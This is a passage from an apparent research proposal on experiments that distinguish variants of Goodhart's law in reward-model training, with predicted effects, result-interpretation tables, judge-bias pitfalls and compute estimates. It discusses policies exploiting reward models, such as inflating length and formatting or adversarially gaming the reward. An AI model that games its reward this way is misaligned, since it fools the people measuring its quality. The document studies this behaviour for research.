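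These errors would average out with unlimited data, but the layer has 4,096 weights for each quality and about 20,000 answers to learn from, so roughly a quarter of the added variance remains as error in the fitted score. If the added errors had twice the variance of true correctness, the error remaining in the fitted score would have half the variance of true correctness. Each set of random errors leaves different mistakes in the fitted score, so the experimenter should repeat the procedure with several sets.

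The weights that combine the scores come from a separate regression, which should use other answers, such as those in HelpSteer. The experimenter trains one policy with the old weights and another with weights refitted to the noisy reading. The table shows the KL version's predictions if people value only correctness, correctness and length correlate at 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The last column compares the policies at equal divergence instead. All changes are in standard deviations of the true quality.

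| Reward model | Reading of correctness | True correctness | Length | Length at 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reading | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Noisy reading, old weights | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.41 |
| Noisy reading, refitted weights | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.50 | +0.60 |

The second row shows inflation and the third neglect.

### Equal accuracy and different prices

Separate scores also make it easy to build two equally accurate reward models, because only the weights have to differ. The experimenter could start from Nvidia's recommended weights and search for a second set that rewards verbosity but ranks just as many held-out pairs correctly. HelpSteer2's validation set has only about 530 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Matching the two models' accuracy reliably requires more pairs, for example from UltraFeedback.

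Before training, the experimenter rewrites answers to measure both sets of weights on answer qualities, then records which qualities they expect each policy to inflate. The rewritten answers should include behaviours that the reference policy rarely shows, such as the deflections that were missing from the early measurements in the Qwen and Llama experiment.

### What each result would mean

| Experiment | Against the multitask model | Against a Goodhart variant | Uninformative |
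|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the prices of length and formatting | The cross effects clearly differ, although training reached the KL optimum | Causal: the effects are equal and well above zero late in training | Both effects are near zero, or they match only in the first steps |
| Factual accuracy in the same runs | Accuracy moves against its measured covariance with length | Omitted attributes: accuracy earns no reward but rises and stays up | Accuracy and length barely covary |
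| Noise in correctness | True correctness gains as much with the noisy reading and refitted weights as with the clean one | Regressional: with the old weights, the reading rises no faster than true correctness. Heavy-tailed: even the highest readings come with real gains | The refitted weights hardly differ from the old ones |
| Equal accuracy, different prices | Measured prices fail to forecast which qualities each policy inflates | Regressional: the real share of the reward gain differs widely. Extremal: quality falls while answers still resemble the rated ones | The prices differ by less than the error in measuring them |

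Testing adversarial Goodhart requires policies of different ability. This variant predicts that the larger OLMo 2 model would do more damage than the smaller one under the same reward model. If the larger model didn't, that would be only weak evidence against the variant, since both models may lack the ability to use adversarial strategies. The generic form of Goodhart's law is consistent with almost any of these results.

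### Pitfalls

Measuring correctness requires a judge, and the obvious candidates may share the reward model's biases. ArmoRM learnt its correctness score partly from HelpSteer, so it may repeat the mistakes of a reward model trained on similar ratings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* also scores the five qualities separately, but *RM-Bench* (2024) found that the model's correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. Separate scores can also become more like a single overall score when they share a network. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains separate scores together with an overall score and describes how they shift in favour of the answer with the higher overall score.

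Even a small shared bias could produce a false cross effect. Suppose a judge credits an answer with 0.2 standard deviations of correctness for each extra standard deviation of length. If training lengthens answers by half a standard deviation, correctness will seem to rise by 0.1 standard deviations even if it hasn't changed. Checking answers against reference works or answer keys avoids this problem where they exist. Elsewhere, the experimenter should use judges from an unrelated model family and show them each pair in both orders. The two judges that Wang, Du and colleagues used chose the same position in both orders for 15% and 17% of pairs.

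The experimenter should define the qualities and publish the forecasts before training. ArmoRM's 19 scores form 171 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level about nine of these would seem to violate symmetry by chance. Wang, Du and colleagues logged every change to their plan, along with the data they had seen when they made it. They also tested one of their statistics, the fall in gold reward from its highest recorded value, on simulated data with no actual loss. It showed an average loss of 0.09 standard deviations, which smoothing the curve reduced to 0.02.

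The reweighted answers show whether training stopped short of the optimum, but the experimenter also has to measure the policy early enough. Wang, Du and colleagues had to repeat their pilot run with measurements every ten steps because the policy had passed 4 nats before the first measurement. Later they kept only the last checkpoint of each run, so they couldn't examine how the invented details had developed. Saving checkpoints at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 nats would avoid both problems.

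Three seeds per condition are probably too few for the symmetry test. Suppose average length and formatting each vary by 0.05 standard deviations between otherwise identical runs. With $k$ seeds per condition, the difference between the two cross effects has a standard error of about $0.1/\sqrt{k}$. If one effect is 0.16 and the other is 0.08, the difference is 1.4 standard errors with three seeds and 2.3 with eight.

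Eight seeds for each of the three conditions make 24 runs. Wang, Du and colleagues needed 30 to 35 GPU-hours per run for models of one to two billion parameters. At that rate, the 24 runs would take 700 to 850 GPU-hours, compared with 1,276 for their whole project. Training a seven-billion-parameter policy would take several times as many. A group with a small budget could use OLMo 2 7B for best-of-16 and train a smaller model, since Wang, Du and colleagues prepared three small reference policies in only 23 GPU-hours.
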